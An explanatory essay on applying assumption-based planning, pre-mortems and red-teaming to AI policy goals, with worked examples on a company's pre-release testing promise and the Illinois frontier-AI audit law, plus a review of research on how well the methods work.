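# Assumption-based planning, pre-mortems and red-teaming applied to AI strategy

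## What it means to stress-test a goal for AI policy

Assumption-based planning, pre-mortems and red-teaming are three methods for finding a plan's weak points before anyone carries it out. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The psychologist Gary Klein described the pre-mortem to business readers in 2007. Red-teaming grew out of military war games, in which some players acted as the enemy. All three methods suit plans that nobody can try out in advance, which include most plans for AI policy.

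AI policy covers the rules that companies, legislatures and governments set for developing and using artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) and compute (the computing power, mostly specialised chips, needed to train and run them). Compute interests policymakers because chips are physical objects that officials can count or stop at a border, which is much harder to do with ideas or software.

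### Intermediate goals

"Make advanced AI safe" is too broad an aim to act on directly, so people who work on AI policy choose intermediate goals, which are narrower aims for the next few years that they hope will make the arrival of advanced AI safer. The think tank Rethink Priorities sent its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* to 229 people in late 2022, and 107 answered. The survey defines these goals as more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention. It gives examples from global health, such as developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines.

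In AI policy, a company might promise not to release a new frontier model until an outside laboratory has tested it for dangerous abilities. A US state might pass a law that requires developers of the largest models to publish a safety plan and fines them if they don't follow it. The United States and China might agree to limit the compute used to train any single model and to admit inspectors to check compliance. Each of these is concrete enough that an observer could tell within a few years whether it had happened.

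Each of these goals is only a means to the outcome people actually want, which is for advanced AI to arrive without a catastrophe. The company could keep its promise while a model did serious damage inside the company before any release. The state could enforce its law and collect safety plans that nobody reads. The two governments could honour their agreement while a third country trained the dangerous model. A stress test therefore has to examine both whether people can reach the goal and whether reaching it would help. The second question is easier to forget because people who campaign for a goal have usually long since decided that it would.

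### Why such goals are hard to test

A treaty on AI cannot be tested like a drug, by giving it to one group and withholding it from another, because the world will go through the arrival of advanced AI only once. State laws are a partial exception, since several states can pass different versions, but the comparison would be poor because the same few companies sell the same models in all of them. Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research group, points out that forecasters also have no record of earlier transitions to advanced AI from which to count successes and failures. The planning methods themselves are hard to test for the same reason. Dewar, Builder and colleagues concede in *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993) that watching a single plan over time cannot prove the method behind it unless a competing plan runs in parallel.

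Feedback also comes late. A promise to hold back dangerous models has no visible effect until a model is dangerous, so a good rule and a useless one can look the same for years. By the time the difference shows, it may be too late to rewrite the rule.

Opponents, or at least people with other interests, also read the plan and adjust to it. A company that dislikes a legal threshold can train a model that falls just below it. Planners tend to misjudge such reactions because they imagine the other side reasoning as they do, an error that the UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) calls mirroring. The handbook's example is Pearl Harbor. American decision-makers knew from intelligence reports that the Japanese authorities doubted they could win a long war, and inferred that Japan would not risk an attack. But the Japanese authorities expected a short war and a negotiated settlement.

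Finally, experts disagree about how fast AI will progress, and the merits of most goals depend on that speed. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026), which drew on consultations with experts in government, universities and industry, describes a wide range of outcomes less than four years away. In 2030, AI outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks on its slow path, and outperforms expert humans at virtually all of them on its fast path. The office declines to say how likely either path is. The most extreme possibility under discussion is an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid AI progress driven by AI systems improving AI systems. A state law that takes three years to move from bill to first enforcement could work well on the slow path and arrive too late on the fast one.

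Earlier attempts to narrow the disagreement made little progress. As Convergence Analysis recounts, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which subject experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, debated existential risks and had an incentive to persuade each other. After months of argument, the two groups still gave very different estimates of the risk that AI would cause human extinction. In a large survey of AI researchers, the answers shifted with the wording of the questions.

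### Three methods and the question behind each

The goal to stress-test is the company's promise not to release any new frontier model until an outside laboratory has tested it for dangerous abilities.

Assumption-based planning starts from the question "What must be true for this to work?" Planners list the assumptions behind an existing plan and pick out those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force a significant change in the plan, and vulnerable if plausible events could break it within the period the plan covers. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning*, a later book with the same title as the 1993 study, illustrates both terms with a dinner for two. The guest's availability is always load-bearing, but it is vulnerable on a first date and fairly solid on a spouse's birthday. The method's five steps end in warning signs to watch for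 and actions to take now. For the company's promise, the list of assumptions would include "the tests can detect a dangerous ability" and "the company will wait even if a rival does not". It should also include "the danger begins at release", which is implicit in the wording of the promise.

In a **pre-mortem**, a team assumes its plan has already failed and explains why, instead of asking what might go wrong. In the version described in *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007), the leader tells a team that already knows the plan that the project has failed spectacularly. Working alone for a few minutes, each member writes down every reason they can think of, including those they would normally consider impolitic to mention. They take turns reading the reasons aloud, starting with the project manager, who later reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan. Klein supports the method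 partly with laboratory work from 1989 and partly with the idea that it makes people feel safer voicing doubts. In one session, an executive suggested that a billion-dollar sustainability project had "failed" because interest waned when the chief executive retired. A team testing the AI promise might suggest that the company released an untested model in 2028 because a competitor had moved first, the board had granted a single exception, and the manager who had fought for the promise had left.

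**Red-teaming** assigns people to attack a plan by asking how they would defeat or exploit it. The UK Ministry of Defence distinguishes a red team, which rigorously challenges a plan and its assumptions, from a red cell, which takes the viewpoint of an adversary or another interested party. It adds that people often confuse the two, and in its wider sense "red team" covers both jobs. A red team playing the company's head of product would look for ways to follow the wording of the promise while defeating its purpose. It could describe the new model as an update to an old one, or choose a laboratory that depends on the company for income and allow it only three days.

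| | Assumption-based planning | Pre-mortem | Red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The text of the promise and the reasoning behind it | The same text, plus the announcement that the promise has failed | The same text, plus an opponent's aims and resources |
| Who takes part | The company's planners, ideally with a reader from outside | The staff who will have to carry out the promise | People with no stake in the promise who know how a product team works |
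| Output | A short list of assumptions that could sink the promise, with warning signs and precautions | A list of reasons for failure, and changes to the promise | Ways to evade or abuse the promise, and the loopholes that allow them |
| Typical blind spot | An assumption that everyone involved shares and so nobody writes down | Causes that nobody in the room knows about | Failures that need no opponent, such as tests that do not work |

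The methods overlap more in practice than in the table. The UK Ministry of Defence lists both the pre-mortem and a simple check of assumptions among the techniques of red-teaming. Its pre-mortem is also more demanding than Klein's, because participants must trace each cause of failure back, step by step, to a decision in the plan that somebody could change. The methods differ mainly in how the participants are related to the plan. Klein relies on insiders who know things they have not said. Members of a red team are freer to criticise the plan because they did not write it, but the planners may resent them or dismiss them as ignorant of the subject. Dewar tries to get some of both advantages by giving the planners' list of assumptions to a newcomer, who may see at once what is missing from it. He acknowledges that no planner can hope to identify every way in which a plan could fail.

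A badly run exercise can do harm. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that if a team uses devil's advocates (members who argue against its plan) only as a formality, it may become more confident in a plan that nobody has really tested. Assumption-based planning, pre-mortems and red-teaming all carry the same risk.

### Red-teaming a plan and red-teaming a model

Companies that build AI models also use "red-teaming" to mean having people try to provoke a model into harmful or incorrect output before the public does. A US executive order of 2023, quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The US government has since rescinded the order, as *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes, but the term is still used this way. *Red-Teaming for Generative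 AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) reviewed recent cases and the research literature, and found that significant questions remain about what the activity includes and what part it could play in regulation.

In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) trace red teaming from Prussian war games through Cold War simulations at RAND to computer security. They argue that in AI it has narrowed from challenging the assumptions behind a project to looking for faults in finished models. They want red teams to start work as soon as someone proposes a system, when the team can still ask whether AI is the right answer to the problem.

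The example of the company's promise involves both activities. The outside laboratory red-teams the model by trying to make it explain, say, how to produce a pathogen. Somebody else would have to red-team the promise by asking how a company in a hurry could get a model past the laboratory's tests or avoid them. A good result from those tests is no evidence about whether the company could do this. In what follows, "red-teaming" on its own refers to plans, and "red-teaming a model" to the other activity.

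### How the three methods differ from forecasting and scenario planning

Forecasting estimates how likely a future is, such as the probability that the company will still be keeping its promise in 2030. Forecasters usually start from a base rate, the frequency of the event in comparable past cases, but many questions about advanced AI have no comparable cases. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress run by the forecasting site Metaculus, the site's predictions only narrowly beat chance, according to an analysis that Convergence Analysis cites. Even with a perfect forecast, such as a 40% chance that the promise survives, the company would still not know which clause to rewrite.

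Scenario planning compares options across several futures. Its users would ask how the company's promise and the state law would each fare if AI progress slows and if it takes off. They first have to decide which futures to consider. One research team reviewed by Convergence Analysis listed 14 uncertain features of AI's development, whose possible values combine into more than 15 million scenarios, and then used expert forecasts and a computer method to reduce them to four. The Government Office for Science works with six uncertainties and five scenarios. It deliberately leaves any new British government action out of the scenarios so that officials can test policies against them. The scenarios therefore don't include anyone's reactions to the policy being tested, and officials have to work those out themselves, as a red team does.

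The three methods begin from the plan and look for what would break it. In a pre-mortem, participants assume for the length of a meeting that the plan has failed, so the list they produce doesn't show how likely failure is. Dewar writes that assumption-based planning isn't driven by the plan's chance of success, and that an assumption counts as vulnerable if a plausible event could overturn it, even if other events are more likely. Planners using this method build each scenario from the failure of a particular assumption. Dewar considers this an advantage over scenarios that organisations buy from consultants, which are often well researched but hard to connect to the decision at hand. For the company's promise, one such scenario would begin on the day a rival releases a stronger model without any outside test, and the planners would have to write down what the company does next.

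## The US Army's long-range plan and the five steps of assumption-based planning

In 1987 RAND began helping the US Army with Army 21, an exercise to work out how the Army should fight 30 years later. The Army's Training and Doctrine Command, which ran the exercise, had extended current trends, described the world they led to, and planned for that world. In their 1993 report, Dewar and his co-authors Carl Builder, William Hix and Morlie Levin accept this approach when the most likely world has, say, at least an even chance of coming about. No single world 30 years ahead is anywhere near that likely. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the Army faced similar uncertainty about the much nearer future.

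RAND's researchers proposed to start from the plan instead. Planners in 1990 could not know what 2020 would look like, but they could identify what their plan assumed about it. Mason (1969) had already argued in *A dialectical approach to strategic planning* that a good planning technique should expose a plan's assumptions so that managers can reconsider them. Assumption-based planning (ABP) turned this idea into a five-step procedure.

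RAND tested a plan called AirLand Battle-Future, a September 1990 draft of the Army's doctrine (its principles for fighting) for up to 15 years ahead. Events in Eastern Europe and the Persian Gulf had already made the existing doctrine out of date. The draft was coherent, and its authors at Fort Leavenworth in Kansas were available to answer questions.

### Finding the assumptions

Dewar and his co-authors define an assumption as an assertion about some characteristic of the future that underlies an organisation's plans or current operations. The definition deliberately covers both true and false assertions. "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" is a judgement based on indirect measurement, although it sounds like a fact. Dewar and his colleagues think the judgements most likely to cause an organisation serious trouble are those it has come to treat as facts.

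Some assumptions are explicit, as when a higher headquarters tells planners to assume that NATO will still exist in 15 years. Others are implicit because nobody has noticed them or nobody wants to raise them. One implicit assumption in the draft doctrine was that the United States would still have a separate army in 15 years. The report calls this a suppressed assumption.

Planners can find implicit assumptions by searching the plan for statements about what the organisation "will" do and asking what each implies about the world. Statements that record a choice are the most useful. "We will stress offensive operations" implies something about future wars, since an army could choose to stress defence, whereas "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" implies very little, because no army would aim for the worst. An anonymous online summary of Dewar's 2002 book, *Assumption-Based Planning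 by James A. Dewar A Tool for Reducing Avoidable Surprises* (2026), also recommends searching for "must", which shows what planners believe about their own capabilities and constraints. For example, planners who write "the logistics system must handle increased volume" are assuming that it can.

RAND added another technique when it tested Force XXI, the Army's concept for operating in the early 21st century. Dewar, Isaacson and Leed point out in *Assumption-Based Planning and Force XXI* that a typical strategic plan describes the future world in one section and the organisation's actions in another, so readers cannot easily see which action responds to what. They rearranged the Force XXI document to pair each assumption with the action it was meant to justify. If an assumption had no matching action, the planners still had decisions to make. Actions with no stated assumption were more interesting,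 because organisations rarely act without a reason, and the unstated reason might hide a weakness that could endanger the whole plan.

For Army 21, the researchers and the draft's writers agreed on 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and eight implicit. They then tested whether each was load-bearing, which the 1993 report calls "important". The assumption "Our long-range weapons will be militarily effective" was important because the doctrine relied on those weapons. "The Army will fight combined with the forces of other nations" failed the test because the plan would stay the same if the Army fought alone, even though the Army had spent a great deal preparing to fight alongside other nations. The report lists nine of the 23 assumptions as a sample and treats only the implicit ones as arguably important.

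### Choosing the assumptions that could break

Planners next need an end date, because every assumption fails eventually. Army 21 looked 25 to 30 years ahead. Planners then list changes that could plausibly happen within that period, which is difficult because experts tend to offer their best guess about what will happen. Dewar and his co-authors tried to counter this tendency with a Delphi exercise, which pools expert opinion in rounds so that no dominant member sways the group.

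Participants had to imagine that they had just woken after sleeping for 30 years, knowing only that there had been no major nuclear war. They had to guess the Army's roles and way of fighting, but first they could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world. The researchers wanted the questions rather than the guesses, since experts would only ask about things they thought might have changed. In the first round they worked alone. In the second, they saw everyone's questions and each wrote ten new ones. In the third, they ranked the new questions and explained how each related to the way the Army fights. Sixteen people started and 14 finished. All of them worked at RAND, though almost half were serving officers on secondment. Dewar later named this the "Rip Van Winkle technique".

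The researchers matched the questions to the assumptions by discussion, without a systematic procedure, and settled on four pairs. They paired the assumption that the Army would keep a primary role in maintaining global stability with the question of whether the United States was still the world's policeman. They paired the assumption about long-range weapons with a question about breakthroughs in weapons technology. The third pair concerned the rise of a rival military power, and the fourth concerned a shift of the Army towards work within the United States.

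For decades the Army had assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. Planners could imagine several ways for this to end, and the one that happened, the disappearance of the Soviet threat, had not seemed the most plausible. The report therefore advises against shortening the list of assumptions early. If the list grows too long, the report suggests dropping the assumptions with the lowest risk, which is roughly an assumption's importance multiplied by the probability that it fails within the planning period. It recommends involving the organisation's leaders in any cuts.

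### Signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions

The Training and Doctrine Command then held a three-day workshop, where participants developed a future "world" around the failure of each of the four assumptions. Signposts were easy to define for the world where American long-range weapons had stopped working. Rivals would have to demonstrate counter-stealth technology before they could deploy it, and the usual delay between the two gave a rough timetable. Participants could not find a single event that would confirm they were heading for the world where the United Nations had taken over peacekeeping from the US Army. The UN had recently sent troops to Croatia, but that could have been an isolated case. Dewar and his co-authors say that a signpost should be unambiguous and hard to fake, and UN deployments met only the second criterion.

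Their example of a successful signpost comes from the strategist Peter Schwartz's account of planning at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform to extract gas from the Troll field in the North Atlantic. The investment made sense only if gas prices stayed high, and they might fall if European countries dropped an informal 35% limit on the Soviet share of their market. Shell's planners reasoned that dropping the limit would take a reform movement in the Soviet Union, so they looked for people who might lead one and identified Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan, among others. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser.

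Shaping actions usually aim to keep an assumption true. To protect the long-range weapons, the workshop recommended funding enough research into threats to precision guidance and stealth, and into ways to defeat those threats. The authors admit that this looks obvious, but the exercise showed how much the Army's doctrine depended on a particular part of its research budget. The Army controlled little of what would bring about the UN world, but the participants decided that they preferred that world to the present, so they looked for shaping actions that would make the assumption fail.

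Hedging actions prepare an organization in case an assumption fails anyway. To find them, planners have to write a new plan as if the assumption had already failed. The participants who imagined the UN world planned to divide the Army into a combat force of three to five divisions, a large reserve for domestic assistance and training, and an active-duty force to train the reserves. They then asked which preparations the Army should begin immediately. Shell hedged by cutting the cost of the Troll platform and refusing to buy other oil companies while prices were high. When the oil price fell, Shell could buy reserves for half of what they had cost six months earlier.

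A hedge can also undermine a shaping action. The report compares this to meeting a wild animal. Standing firm may prevent an attack, but backing away to get a head start may provoke one. Some hedges therefore have to be kept secret, or delayed until the shaping action is clearly failing.

No organisation can take every precaution at once, so the report includes a test for deciding what can wait. Planners first ask whether they would get warning that the assumption was failing. If so, they ask whether the warning would leave enough time to complete the action. If not, they ask whether they could act quickly enough after the failure. If there would be too little time in either case, leaders should consider taking the action now.

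### Why the plan has to come first

*The essence of Assumption-Based Planning*, the opening chapter of Dewar's 2002 book, calls ABP a "post-planning" tool because it needs a finished plan to work on. RAND learned the importance of this when Dewar and his co-authors tried the method on an early version of the Army's modernisation programme, which ranked all the equipment the Army might want without regard to cost. They found only vague assumptions, because a list with no budget could cover almost any future. Fitting the programme to a budget forced the Army to favour some futures over others, and the researchers then judged the programme ready for the method.

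The same applies to AI policy. An analyst can do little with a manifesto that calls for audits, licences, international inspections and more safety research until its supporters say which of these they would give up to get the others. A law is easier to analyse because its text is public and legislators have already bargained over what to include.

Dewar (2009) calls testing and improving existing plans a "relatively narrow niche" in *Beyond ABP as a post-planning tool*, a chapter of the same book that the publisher later put online. Planners can stop partway through the method. For Force XXI, the Army asked RAND for only the first two steps and left the rest to its own planners.

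### A worked example: yearly audits in Illinois

The following example, which is the author's own and not RAND's, applies the five steps to SB 315, an AI safety law that the governor of Illinois signed on 6 July 2026. State Senator Mary Edly-Allen said the aim was to put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*). California and New York had already imposed safety and reporting duties on large AI developers. Illinois went further by requiring an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

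The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer of such models with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year counts as a "large frontier developer". From 1 January 2028 it must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", its own rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An independent auditor must check each year whether the developer has complied with these duties.

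The planning period here runs to the end of 2030, which allows for three yearly audits. Statutes say "shall" where company plans say "will", so that is the word to search for. The audit requirement rests on at least six assumptions:

1. Competent and independent auditors will be available. The Act requires an auditor with experience of employing or hiring experts in frontier-model safety, and forbids auditor and developer to hold a financial interest in each other. Many of the people with that expertise may work for the developers.
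2. The dangerous developers will have revenues above $500 million. A start-up with billions from investors and nothing yet to sell would escape the audit, however capable its model. The Act gives no reason for the figure.
3. Developers will write demanding rules for themselves. The auditor checks whether a developer has followed its framework and met its other duties, not how dangerous its models are. A developer with a lax framework could pass.
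4. Developers will comply rather than pay. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, or 0.2% and 0.6% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company covered.
5. The federal government will let the law stand. Illinois passed it despite what Levi and colleagues describe as strong opposition from the Trump administration to any state law that regulates AI developers.
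6. One audit a year will be enough.

The penalties and the revenue threshold matter, but Illinois could change those numbers without redesigning the law, and developers below the threshold must still report serious incidents within 72 hours. A shortage of auditors is a more serious worry. The shortage would be worse if auditors had to test models for dangerous abilities, which takes rarer skills than checking a company's conduct against its own documents. A federal override would do the most damage because it could end the audits altogether, but it would happen in public, so supporters would know they needed a new plan. The assumptions about demanding rules and yearly audits are the weakest, because both could fail while every developer passed its audit.

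Suppose the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take, doubles every four months. It would double three times between yearly audits, an eightfold increase. A company whose best model could handle two-hour tasks at its first audit would have one that could handle 16-hour tasks, or two working days, at its second. If doubling took six months, the increase would be fourfold. At the four-month rate, Illinois would need three audits a year to limit the increase between audits to one doubling.

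An eightfold increase in task length doesn't mean an eightfold increase in danger, and the Act doesn't rely on the audit alone. Developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments whenever they release a new or substantially modified model, and must send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. But developers write those summaries themselves. The Act also requires them to review their frameworks only once a year, so both the frameworks and the independent audit could lag behind the models.

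A suitable signpost for the yearly audit would be a developer's report that a new model has crossed a danger threshold that none of its models had reached at the last audit. These reports are public and come out no later than the model. As a shaping action, state officials could press developers to promise in their frameworks to have an extra audit whenever a model crosses such a threshold. The promise would be enforceable, because the Act penalises a large developer that breaks its own framework. As a hedge, legislators could draft an amendment now that ties audits to new abilities as well as to the calendar. They shouldn't wait for the signpost, because an amendment could be slow to take effect. The audit duty itself begins almost 18 months after the governor's signature. If an amendment took as long, task length would grow about 23-fold in the meantime at the four-month rate.

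For the assumption about demanding rules, the signpost would be two developers loosening the same safety threshold within a year. One such change might reflect new evidence that a danger was smaller than people had thought, but two would suggest that competition was pushing standards down. Outsiders could see these changes because developers must publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. The shaping action would be to persuade standards bodies to set minimum thresholds, since each framework has to explain how the developer incorporates national and international standards. The hedge would be to draft minimum thresholds that the legislature could write into the law. This hedge could hurt the shaping action. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald, a newspaper in the Chicago suburbs, but they might cooperate less with the standards bodies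 if they saw legislators preparing a stricter law.

### Limits and evidence

Signposts only help if somebody monitors them, so Dewar and his co-authors advise planners to name an agency to watch each one. But organisations often lose interest in assumptions once the plan is finished. Marshall, writing for the National Defense University's press, warns that US military doctrine can give the impression that managing assumptions stops when a plan goes into execution. Neglecting assumptions is particularly dangerous in AI policy, where some of those behind a 2024 plan for company commitments have already failed. An army has a staff responsible for its plans, but the legislators who wrote a law may leave office. Illinois has a partial remedy. From 2029, its emergency management agency must report every year on AI safety and may recommend changes to the Act.

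Planners will also miss any assumption that nobody in the process can name. The 1993 report expresses the hope that repeating the exercise will fill the gaps over time, but a law on fast-moving technology may not last long enough for many repetitions. Many people also lack the skill to name assumptions. BetterEvaluation's *Assumption based planning tool*, a page for programme evaluators, presents a version by the evaluator Bob Williams, who combined ABP with an exercise about what helps and hinders a goal because of "most people's inability to work with assumptions".

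Iley and Bil, in *Towards a Proposed Process to Manage Assumptions*, point out that ABP deals with assumptions about the future, not about how the plan itself will perform. This keeps the list short but could hide a flaw in the plan's design. In the Illinois example, a strict user of the method might ask whether auditors will exist without asking whether a compliance audit makes anyone safer. The list above includes that question only as a prediction that companies will write demanding rules.

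The method also handles combinations of failed assumptions poorly. Ten vulnerable assumptions can fail in 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations, so Dewar and his co-authors recommend considering them one at a time unless a combination is clearly important. In Illinois, lax frameworks and infrequent audits would be worse together than either alone. RAND later developed Robust Decision Making, in which analysts use computer models to test a plan against a very large number of possible futures and look for the conditions under which it fails. RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* includes an example in which researchers used it to look for a robust mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies.

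There is little evidence that ABP improves outcomes, and much of it comes from the method's developers. The 1993 report judges the method by whether planners find it useful, and calls it a success because Army planners had adopted it. By 2002 Dewar could list users in four US military services, at least two foreign militaries, a large water district and a Fortune 100 company. He acknowledges that nobody can directly count the surprises a method has prevented, and offers cases instead. In one, RAND found that proposed Army doctrine assumed a continuing American lead in long-range weapons, and the Army changed the text to say how important that lead was. The lead then held, so the change was never tested.

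In *Comparing Alternative U.S. Counterterrorism Strategies*, Lempert, Trujillo and colleagues applied the method outside the organisations that make plans and asked whether it could improve debate about terrorism, which is a different question from whether the resulting plans work better.

The Force XXI study suggests that the method adds something more modest. Its most significant finding was that the Army's concept dealt poorly with operations other than war, which Dewar and colleagues describe as a problem the Army already knew well. A new finding can also come too late. In late 2000, RAND told a manufacturing company that its plans appeared to assume an endless economic boom. The head of planning was taken aback but agreed to consider a downturn, and the market fell before the company had finished doing so.

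## The experiments behind the pre-mortem, and pre-mortems of AI safety work

A pre-mortem is much easier for planners than assumption-based planning. It takes about an hour, and participants need no practice in naming assumptions because they only have to explain an imagined failure. Psychologists have also tested it in controlled experiments, most of which measured people's confidence in a plan. Very few measured whether the plan then worked better.

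### How Klein's procedure works

Klein had already set out the steps of his 2007 article in a 2003 book, *The Power of Intuition*. *The Pre-Mortem*, a training sheet for US National Weather Service staff, follows the book and fills in the details. The team sets aside about an hour. The leader pretends to look into a crystal ball and announces a disaster so embarrassing that the team members are no longer speaking to each other. The ball doesn't show the cause, so everyone spends three minutes writing down possible reasons. They then go round the room, each reading out one reason at a time while a facilitator lists them on a whiteboard, until nobody has any left. The team deals with the two or three most worrying items and arranges another meeting about the rest. It then reviews the list every three or four months for problems that may be emerging.

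Several of these details guard against common problems in meetings. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 review by contractors who run sites for the US Department of Energy, forbids talking during the writing so that the most vocal people don't steer everyone else. Participants read out one reason per turn because the first speaker could otherwise use up most of the next person's list. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes a session at a technology company where the project leader read first to show that the meeting was about honest disclosure. After three rounds, the biggest problems on the whiteboard were getting senior managers to sign off on the system and persuading people to learn it.

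Klein argues that ordinary worrying about a plan is less productive than a pre-mortem because people unconsciously assume the plan will work. He also considers the pre-mortem more effective than a red team, which usually costs too much to bring back for repeated meetings. His examples depend on information that somebody in the room already had. *The premortem*, Collins's online review of the method, retells one about a military project to write algorithms for planners of air campaigns. During the pre-mortem, a previously silent team member said that the algorithms would not run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers knew of a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it, and the project went on to use it.

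An invented pre-mortem of the Illinois audit law shows how the output differs from a list of assumptions. In 2027, before the first audits, the state's emergency management agency brings together one of its officials, an auditor and a safety engineer from a large developer. The facilitator tells them that it is January 2031, every large developer has passed three yearly audits, and a model from one of them has helped somebody kill 60 people. The engineer writes that the developer trained the model a month after the auditor left. The auditor writes that the audit firm softened the wording of its doubts because it wanted to be hired again. The official writes that the agency's only AI specialist resigned in 2029 and nobody took over her reading. The engineer's reason adds little to the list, because a careful reader of the law could already identify the assumption that one audit a year is enough.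 The other two reasons are new, and people are more likely to learn of such problems by working in an agency or audit firm than by reading the law.

### What the "30 percent" figure measured

Descriptions of the pre-mortem often include the claim that it makes people 30% better at foreseeing problems. The figure comes from research published in 1989 by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington on prospective hindsight, which means imagining that a future event has already happened and then explaining it. According to Collins, people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined it had certainly occurred than when they imagined it only might occur, and the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good.

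Klein's 2007 article describes the result differently, saying that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". But nobody had checked whether the reasons were correct. If a team that would have listed 10 reasons lists 13 instead, the extra three might include the one that makes the plan fail, or they might be useless. EFCOG, citing Klein's article, changed the claim again when it told nuclear contractors that the technique had increased the ability to identify *risks* by *up to* 30%.

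A leader who announces that a plan has failed both places the failure in the past and makes it certain. Collins ties the 1989 result to certainty. Elizabeth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins, who tested the pre-mortem itself in 2010, attributed its effect partly to certainty and partly to the focus on reasons for failure. If they are right, the crystal ball and the imaginary date matter little, and the leader's important job is to stop anyone from replying that the plan will probably be fine.

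### Effects on confidence

In the 2010 experiment, which Collins summarises, 178 university students evaluated a lockdown plan for an H1N1 influenza outbreak. The researchers compared five conditions, including a pre-mortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons alone. The pre-mortem reduced students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as either list did. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the pre-mortem group.

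This is good evidence that the exercise makes people less sure of a plan, although one of the three researchers had invented it. But a fall in confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with, and the researchers could judge that only if they knew how likely the plan was to succeed. McKinsey Quarterly nevertheless tells executives that pre-mortems reduce *over*confidence more than other methods do. Confidence may have risen later because the students repaired the plan, or simply because they had more confidence to regain.

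Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, used a much simpler plan. Students imagined an email from their university warning of a possible security breach and giving them five days to change their passwords. In the first experiment, 53 students rated their confidence in the plan from 0 to 100, completed one of three tasks and then rated it again. Some explained why the plan had completely failed (the pre-mortem), some explained why it had completely succeeded, and the rest did an unrelated task. Confidence fell furthest in the pre-mortem group, a large effect (0.81 standard deviations). The students who imagined success did not differ significantly from those who did the unrelated task. Both imagined outcomes were equally certain, so certainty alone cannot explain the larger drop, which depended on explaining a failure.

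In their second experiment, 43 students did a pre-mortem alone or with group discussion, and the researchers found no significant difference in confidence. They took this as a sign that discussion does no harm, but with only about 20 students in each condition, they could have missed a small or moderate effect.

The poster *Problems with Premortems*, by Gandhi, Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer (2021), makes the most serious criticism of the method. Across three preregistered studies and a pilot, 2,345 people predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal or solved anagrams. Those doing a pre-mortem imagined that they had done badly and listed at least two reasons. Others imagined that they had done well, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did nothing. The pre-mortem again lowered confidence, especially compared with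 imagining success. But people doing it were also more likely to blame things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, rather than their own skill or effort. When participants could improve their results, for instance by doing more research or changing a prediction, those who had done a pre-mortem were no more likely to do so.

Gandhi and her colleagues call the blaming self-serving, which may be too harsh for some of the tasks. Luck decides many basketball games, and the people who credited an imagined success to their own skill may have been the ones who were wrong. The participants were also individuals considering their own performance, whereas Klein designed the method for teams with a shared plan. The finding that participants were no more likely to act is harder to dismiss. A company that imagined breaking its promise to hold back untested models could easily list reckless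 rivals, hostile politicians and bad timing as causes. Every item might be accurate, and the company still would not know what to change. The UK Ministry of Defence's version, which makes participants trace each cause back to a decision in the plan, is a sensible remedy, but Gandhi and her colleagues did not test it.

### Effects on plans and results

Two tests measured more than confidence. In 2016 Gallop and colleagues ran an experiment, which Collins describes in detail, with 101 experienced programme managers and engineers. The researchers randomly assigned participants to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem. Every team then had 45 minutes to identify risks in and recommend changes to the same plan, which was to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact.

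A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. A risk had to score above 70 for both creativity and plausibility to count as high quality. The plan came from a historical case, so the panel could also check whether a team had named the serious risks that people had missed at the time. The pre-mortem teams identified significantly more high-quality risks, suggested more effective changes and were better at finding those missed risks.

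This is much better evidence than the 30% figure, because the researchers compared the reasons participants imagined with what had actually gone wrong. But the study was small. Its 101 participants worked in teams of four to six, which makes 17 to 25 teams, or roughly ten for each technique. They were also engineers judging an engineering project. They had spent their careers watching such projects go wrong, and nobody has that kind of experience with an international agreement on advanced AI.

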